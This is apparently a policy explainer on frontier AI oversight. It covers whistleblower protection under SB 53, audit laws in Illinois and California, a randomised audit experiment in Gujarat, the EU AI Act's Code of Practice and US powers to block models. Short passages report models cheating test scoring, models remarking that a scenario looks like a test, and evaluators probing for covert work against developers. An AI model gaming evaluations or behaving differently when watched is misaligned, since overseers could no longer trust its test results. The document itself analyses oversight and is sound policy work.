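All these duties depend on the company recognising an incident and admitting it. An employee may be the only other source, and may stay silent for fear of being fired. SB 53 therefore bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager.

California already protected employees who report suspected violations of the law, so anyone on a developer's staff is now protected if they report that it concealed an incident it had to disclose. SB 53 adds protection for employees who warn of a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law, but only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could include many staff, such as anyone working on information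 security, or only part of a safety team. A court may have to decide which employees qualify.

If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to, say, their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report (AGORA).

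The narrow definition of an incident also weakens this route. Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to report the Hugging Face breach in July. If SB 53 did not require the company to report the breach, the employee could not have accused the company of violating the statute by failing to do so. They could have tried to show a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only by meeting the statute's threshold for casualties or damage. LawAI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from speaking up. The employee might have done better to report a suspected violation of computer crime law, which California's general whistleblower rules would cover.

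SB 53 doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers rely on both to test their models. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so the threat of a private lawsuit probably matters more to a large company. New York's general whistleblower law is broader because it covers contractors and protects warnings of serious danger to even one person. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been with a House committee since May 2025, but the committee has not yet met to amend and vote on it.

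## Who should test and audit the most capable models?

Checking a frontier model involves several jobs that need different skills, so no single body is suited to all of them. Government institutes are well placed to test for weapons risks, private evaluators can look for misbehaviour that a developer has missed, and auditors can compare a company's records with its safety plan. In 2028 Illinois will become the first state to require an independent audit, but its law covers only the comparison with the plan and lets the developer choose and pay the auditor.

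### Three checks that people confuse

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into an imitation network. A safeguard assessment examines whether the protections around the model are good enough. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what the law or its own plan requires.

Capability tests, safeguard tests and compliance audits can produce different findings about the same model. Suppose a test shows that a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The developer adds a filter, and outside experts get past it in an afternoon. A compliance auditor could still find that the company followed its plan, because it installed the filter it had promised.

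| Check | What the checker needs | Who does it today |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability evaluation** | The model, ideally with its safeguards off, and experts in the subject | Developers, government institutes, private evaluators |
| **Safeguard assessment** | The safeguards as users will meet them, people trying to defeat them, and a view of how much risk is acceptable | Developers, government institutes, private evaluators |
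| **Compliance audit** | Internal records, unredacted documents and staff who will talk | Mainly developers' own staff; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 |

Developers do most of the testing, since they have the model first and know how to get the most out of it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a cycle in which a company tests, fixes what it finds and tests again before deciding on a release. The company also decides when to stop testing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes Miles Brundage as saying that companies "kind of write their own rules". Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now runs a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits.

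Several governments run institutes that test AI models, including the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2024, under earlier names, these two reported on a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that publicly known techniques usually got past its built-in safeguards. They did not say whether Anthropic should release the model, which was already on sale.

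Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons, and they don't depend on a developer hiring them again. But they see unreleased models only if the companies agree, and neither institute can block a release or is responsible for auditing whether a company follows its plan. Governments also aren't wholly neutral, since they buy AI systems and want their own industries to succeed.

Private evaluators are mostly small non-profits. OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators after California sued it over the Hugging Face breach. The agreements are part of the voluntary push to embed outsiders in the labs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess how well OpenAI aligns and monitors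 models in its largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on the job, evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. As ITPro describes them, none of the four assignments is an audit of whether OpenAI followed its safety framework.

Evaluators also need employees who will speak freely, since access to source code would not make up for employees' silence. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also says that former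 colleagues are now afraid to speak.

### What Illinois and California require

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate had voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. Those two laws regulate auditors but don't require frontier developers to hire one.

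| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must a frontier developer have an audit?** | Yes, every year from 2028, if its revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No |
| **Who approves the auditor?** | Nobody | A state agency designates organizations that apply | A state agency keeps a register, which auditors must join from 2029 |
| **What may the auditor see?** | All materials "reasonably necessary", unredacted | Not specified | Not specified, but the report must list gaps in access |
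| **Who gets the audit report?** | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state | Not specified | The audited company |
| **Does a good result protect the company in court?** | No | A court may consider the audit, but it isn't conclusive | No provision |

Much of SB 315 copies California's SB 53, including the safety framework and its ten topics. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that developers follow these frameworks. Illinois addresses this with an audit, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out in some detail.

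The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Nobody has settled standards for frontier AI equivalent to those in accounting, so the first few auditors will probably set them through their own work. The FRONTIER Act would add federal audits and accreditation.

The developer has to show the auditor unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, along with other necessary materials. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act gives the auditor no explicit right to interview staff.

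The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the text lets the developer redact what they see. This may be a drafting slip, because another clause exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests the drafters expected officials to have one.

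A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a later violation. It does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations after a bad report, though the Attorney General can sue it for breaking its own framework. Nor does a good report give it immunity. Developers come closest to a safe harbour if they follow a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, and that law must itself require comparable audits.

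I would expect the narrow scope to matter more than the penalties.

The auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks, published reports and honest statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for incidents without checking whether it reported them on time. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the developer's thresholds are sensible or its safeguards strong, so it may have to approve a developer that carefully follows a weak plan.

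California's SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The criteria must cover expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization, for instance after a misleading audit report or a cybersecurity lapse. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

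Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls his law a voluntary framework. Earlier versions were more ambitious. A California State Assembly analysis describes one that would have created a special commission and two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for best practice. In another, certification might have protected developers from liability, according to the summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026). The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer could present its audit to a jury, but the injured party could still point out what the auditor missed.

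AB 1405 works more like a business register with rules of conduct. From 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with state AI law must register. Applicants must describe their methods and list any accreditations, but the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not require them to pass an exam. Registered auditors may not review their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

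Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to define what counts as an adequate audit.

### When the audited company picks and pays

Illinois and SB 813 both forbid a fee that depends on the audit's result, so a company can't pay more for a clean report. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, quotes evaluators as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

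Conflicts of interest have undermined independent assessment in finance. Before the 2008 crash, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. They list other pressures on AI assessors, who may own shares in a developer they used to work for, depend on one company for most of their income, or hope for a job there. Illinois bans financial interests between the developer and the auditing firm, which addresses some of these pressures, but the ban doesn't mention future jobs.

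More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to let evaluators decide what to publish and to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists would go further by having companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

### The Gujarat experiment

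An experiment in India tested a similar reform. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who measured emissions and sent a report to the regulator. The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

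Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audits were largely worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements. Their reports tended to put pollution just below the legal limit, and 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit.

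The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the old system. In the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
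- In the second year they paid for accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Audit firms that worked in both groups at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

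The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues have some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

### How much of this is in the AI laws?

Illinois and California let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Neither state provides for a second team to repeat part of an audit or rewards auditors for accuracy. California will be able to remove bad auditors, as Gujarat could before the experiment. Illinois has no rule on rotating auditors, which Gujarat already had. It does require developers to publish the audit reports, so journalists and rival auditors can look for weak ones, but redactions may hide the parts they would need.

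Illinois could adopt some of the missing features fairly easily. SB 315 already charges large developers for the cost of administering it, and legislators could extend that charge to pay for audits. With perhaps a dozen developers, the state could also recheck part of every audit instead of rechecking a fifth of the audits. Random assignment would be harder, because few firms can do the work and some will have conflicts with a particular developer, but a state official could still choose from the qualified firms without conflicts.

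Rechecking would also be less conclusive than in Gujarat. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two auditors can disagree in good faith about whether a company has kept a vague promise, as Wang and colleagues' scorers did over the 2023 White House commitments. Rechecking would be much easier if the developer's plan contained dates, numbers and named tests.

### Why a pass mark is hard to write

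Regulators can't yet measure the danger of AI models well enough for a performance standard to work. Under such a standard, which a legislature might prefer to paperwork requirements, the law would forbid the release of any model that scores too high on a test of dangerous capabilities.

A model's test results can depend on how the tester scores cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026 it gave three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and warned that they were not robust. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that succeeds at more than half of 100 hacking tasks. A model solves 45 without cheating, gets credit for 20 more by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and fails 35. If cheating counts as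 failure, the model scores 45 per cent and the company can release it. If cheating counts as success, it scores 65 per cent, and if the tester discards those attempts, it scores 45 out of 80, or 56 per cent. Either of these results would make the release illegal. There is a case for counting the cheating as success, since a model that breaks the scoring software has shown some hacking ability.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's output sometimes included remarks that the scenario appeared to be a test. A model that behaves better during tests would mislead a regulator much as Volkswagen's software did, even if nobody had designed it to. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't easily prove that a model hasn't detected the test.

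Test suites also become less useful as models improve. When researchers published MMLU, a large set of exam questions, in 2020, GPT-3 got about 44 per cent of them right. By 2023 GPT-4 got about 86 per cent. Once models solve nearly everything in a suite, their scores no longer show which is more capable, or by how much. A legal limit on scores in that suite would then forbid every new model, whether or not it was more dangerous than earlier ones.

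Test results also may not hold in real-world use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to be sure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when testers move from a single model to a system, and more again with several agents working together. "It's a mess," she said. Testing one model alone would have been little help in predicting the Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents acted together.

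### Requiring competent tests instead

A law can require good testing without specifying what score is safe. In the 1970s, American investigators discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories had falsified safety studies of drugs and chemicals. The Food and Drug Administration responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice, which cover staff training, written protocols, independent quality checks and record-keeping, but not the results a drug must achieve.

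An AI version could require a developer to test a model before releasing it or using it widely in-house, with the tools a capable attacker would have, and with the safeguards both on and off. The developer would keep the logs, disclose any sign that the model had recognised the test, and report the score under each way of counting cheating. An outside team would repeat a sample of the tests. An inspector could check all of this without knowing how dangerous a score of 56 per cent is. AB 1405 already contains one such rule, which requires auditors to list what they didn't assess and what they couldn't see.

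Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they assess only to satisfy a law, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that companies test for show when no law makes them test properly. The Gujarat audits lend some support to both concerns, since they were compulsory but still mostly for show until the auditors had a reason to report truthfully.

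Competent testing would still leave somebody to decide whether the results are acceptable. Under the laws in Illinois and California, that is the developer.

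## How does the European Union combine a general law with a detailed code?

In the European Union, too, the developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, but it must justify its decision to a regulator that can overrule the decision. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, briefly states a few duties for developers of general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet them. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, and so far it has mainly asked companies for information.

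### From one clause to a report on a model

Articles 51 to 55 of the act place extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of any general-purpose model must generally keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also notify the Commission. *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds four duties: test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

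The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is a single clause. It covers risks from developing, selling and using a model, but it gives no method for measuring them and sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies a procedure in its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which contains ten commitments. The table shows what these commitments require for this duty and what they leave to the company.

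| Step | What a signatory must do | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Identify risks** | Cover four named risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation) and look for others | Which other risks count as systemic |
| **Analyse them** | Run tests that are at least state of the art, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity | The methods, and whether an estimate is a number or a word such as "moderate" |
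| **Set limits** | Define measurable levels of model ability for each named risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | Where those levels lie |
| **Decide** | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, after allowing a safety margin | What is acceptable, and how large the margin is |
| **Mitigate** | Add safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them, and protect the model from theft | Most of the safeguards |

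The requirement to protect against theft is unusually specific and close to a performance standard. Signatories must plan for attackers including a team roughly as skilled as ten experienced professionals, with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The limits on dangerous abilities are also measurable, but each company sets its own.

Suppose a developer sets its limit for biological weapons risk at the point where a model enables 30 per cent of novices to complete a set of laboratory planning tasks. In a trial, 25 per cent succeed. The developer can't yet conclude that the model is below the limit, because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do. The code requires it to allow an "appropriate" margin for this, but doesn't specify the size. With a margin of eight percentage points, the developer must treat the model as having reached the limit and add the safeguards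 that its own framework lists for that level, whereas with a margin of three points it could release the model without them.

The company records all this in two documents. The first is its safety framework, which describes the procedure and the limits for all its models. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of final approval. The second is a Model Report for each model, in which the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable events would undermine that explanation. The report must also include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports by outside evaluators. If no outside evaluators took part, the company must justify that.

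The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept it up to 15 working days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first. The Office may therefore receive the full report after the model is public, and nobody has to approve it before release. The company must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

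The code gives regulators more information than California's SB 53 does, but it may give the public less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks. The code does address a weakness Zhu found in companies' accounts of their revisions, because every update must include a list of changes explaining how and why the framework changed.

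The code also gives outside evaluators some of what they requested from developers in their September letter. After releasing a model, signatories must usually give enough evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 working days.

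### What does a company gain by signing?

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would get by proving compliance in other ways. LawAI notes that the Commission has also said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that signatories can count on "increased trust".

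This falls short of a safe harbour. The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 55, regulators presume that a company complies with the law only if it follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Developers may rely on the code until such a standard is published. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow the code, which does not match Article 55.

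A company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. It can also expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission can't fine anyone just for departing from the code, because it has to prove a breach of the act, but a signatory that ignores the code loses its easiest way of proving that it complied with the act. In California, by contrast, a large developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law.

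In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The list is shorter than in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and the Commission gives no reason. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta did not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

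The safety chapter probably has no practical effect on most of the 21. Its chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have models capable enough to fall under it, according to their statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, but as a signatory of the code it is still committed to developing, selling and using a model only if the risks are acceptable. Anthropic decides what "acceptable" means and could weaken its criteria, but it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, which a purely voluntary policy doesn't require.

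### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to comply with the act or reduce a risk. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Before ordering anything, the office may negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can turn a promise the developer makes in those talks into a legal obligation.

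The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

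The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The other set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models in use.

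The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security tests in which their models broke into other organizations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Lawyers still disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. LawAI cites one view under which a developer preparing a model for the European market must comply with the act from the start, but the Commission can enforce this only after the launch.

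No order or fine appears to have followed by early December, which isn't surprising after four months. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects a similar start here, with more corrective orders than large fines, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine (Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026)).

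The Office also seeks information that companies don't volunteer. It has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's model. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the Office, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

Staffing may be the main constraint. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the most capable models small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, hired faster and paid much more than usual. A developer can defend a badly chosen safety margin at great length in a Model Report, and an official without the right training may not notice the problem.

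### Why Europe postponed its more prescriptive rules

The AI Act is more prescriptive about uses of AI it classes as high-risk, in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and about AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies must manage risks, check their training data, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and assess whether the system conforms to the act before selling it. Some rules are very specific. For example, if a face recognition system identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

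Other requirements still lack detail. The act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't specify how often software that sorts job applications may be wrong, or how its maker should test for bias. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards that would supply these details, but the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025.

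The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore postponed the high-risk rules. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main group of duties was due to apply. According to its preamble, compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities and the bodies that assess conformity.

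A company can legally comply without a harmonised standard, so the rules could still be applied while the standards were missing. But each company would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" required, without the presumption of conformity to protect it if it guessed wrong. A large developer can pay lawyers and engineers to do this, but a small firm selling a single hiring tool may not be able to. The regulator would also have little to compare the firm's answer with.

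The rules for general-purpose models had a similar gap, but the code filled it just in time. The drafters had about nine months, missed a target of May 2025 and finished three weeks before the duties began to apply. Enforcement started a year after that, so companies had time to adjust. The task was also easier than writing standards, because far fewer companies needed the hardest chapter, and 13 independent experts could settle disputes that standards committees resolve by consensus. The experts also avoided some of the hardest questions by requiring the "state of the art" and letting developers set the limits.

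This suggests that a legislature shouldn't set a starting date that depends on an unwritten standard unless it provides something to use in the meantime. The Commission first proposed that the new dates depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. This would have avoided applying the rules before companies could follow them, but companies wouldn't have known when to be ready, and those that disliked the rules would have had a reason to delay the standards. The final dates are fixed, so legislators will face the same choice if the standards are late again.

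Delay also means that a person whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan has to rely for longer on older discrimination and data protection laws. Legislators don't always wait for standards. The same amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such images if the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a principle that can apply without a technical standard.

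### Is the code too soft or too heavy?

Some critics object that companies covered by the code helped to write it. More than 1,000 organizations and individuals contributed, including model developers, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had separate workshops with the lead drafters, while other participants had much less access. The signatories now also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code.

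But independent experts wrote the text, and some of them wanted stronger oversight than Europe has. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, Schuett's co-author, and the evaluation researcher Anka Reuel. The drafters also needed to hear from developers, who know the most about how their models work. The text gives evaluators a right to publish and officials a right to unredacted reports, which it probably would not do if it had been written mainly to please those companies.

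The code is soft more because of what it leaves open. Two companies can set very different limits for biological weapons and both follow the code, unless the AI Office is willing to tell one of them its limit is too high. The office can do so because the duty to mitigate risks is binding whatever the code says. But a court might disagree about what the clause requires, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively (European Commission's *General FAQ*).

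Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Article 55, for example, doesn't mention random samples or evaluators' right to publish. A company can refuse to sign, but the code isn't entirely voluntary if refusing leads to more questions from the regulator.

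The Commission says the code helps companies meet their existing duties "without creating new ones", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. This is legally correct, but in practice a company that has not signed the code still has to produce evidence of compliance that the Commission finds about as convincing, and the code is the obvious comparison.

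How much extra work the code creates depends on what developers were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with companies' public documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. This suggests that much of the code was familiar to the larger developers, although the study covered only a draft, and a relevant passage doesn't prove that a company does everything the measure requires.

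A developer could also use one document as the basis for complying with both the European code and California's SB 53. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluator METR, draws on both. Smaller companies may write less detailed reports, and a model that is no riskier than one already assessed needs less work. The heaviest new burden for a large developer is probably having to defend its choice of limits in writing to officials who can ask for more.

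## When should a government be able to block or stop a model?

The case for letting a government stop a model is strongest when a release can't be undone or the danger is immediate. But officials can use this power well only if they already know what a company is building. Members of Congress have proposed several versions, from orders that expire within weeks to an outright ban, but none has passed. Without such a law, the Trump administration used export controls to stop two models in June 2026.

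### Who acts first, and who has to prove what

| Power | Who must act first | Who has to prove what | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior approval** | The company, by applying | The company must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays off the market |
| **Power to block a release** | Officials, before the release | The government must show that the model is too dangerous | The company releases it |
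| **Emergency order** | Officials, at any time | The government must show an urgent danger, often on thin evidence at first | The company carries on |
| **Ban** | The legislature, in advance | The government must show that the model fits the banned description; proof of safety is no defence | The release is still illegal, but nobody punishes it |

The burden of proof matters more for AI than for most products because neither side can prove much. If a developer can't show that its model is safe and officials can't show that it is dangerous, whoever has the burden loses. If models need prior approval, an understaffed agency will also delay safe ones. If the agency only has the power to block models, dangerous ones may be released without being examined.

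### The models Washington stopped in June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

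The government was able to use export controls to take a model off the market within a day, without any AI statute. But they were a poor fit, because officials were worried about what the models could do, while the order restricted who could use them. It ended up shutting out Americans too. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

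### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into tiers, with each tier also subject to the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
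| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| **Large** | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
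| **Very large** | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

Breaking these duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10,000 a day for failing to register. Much of the bill resembles the state laws, but the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could not comply by publishing a plan that promises almost nothing, as it can in California. The yearly audit is like the one in Illinois, but auditors would have an explicit right of access to staff.

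The licensed assessor has a harder job than the auditor because it must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year but might cause a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the yearly chance of that catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. It fails if the chance is 1 in 400, because the expected loss is then $25 billion, but nobody can yet tell those two probabilities apart.

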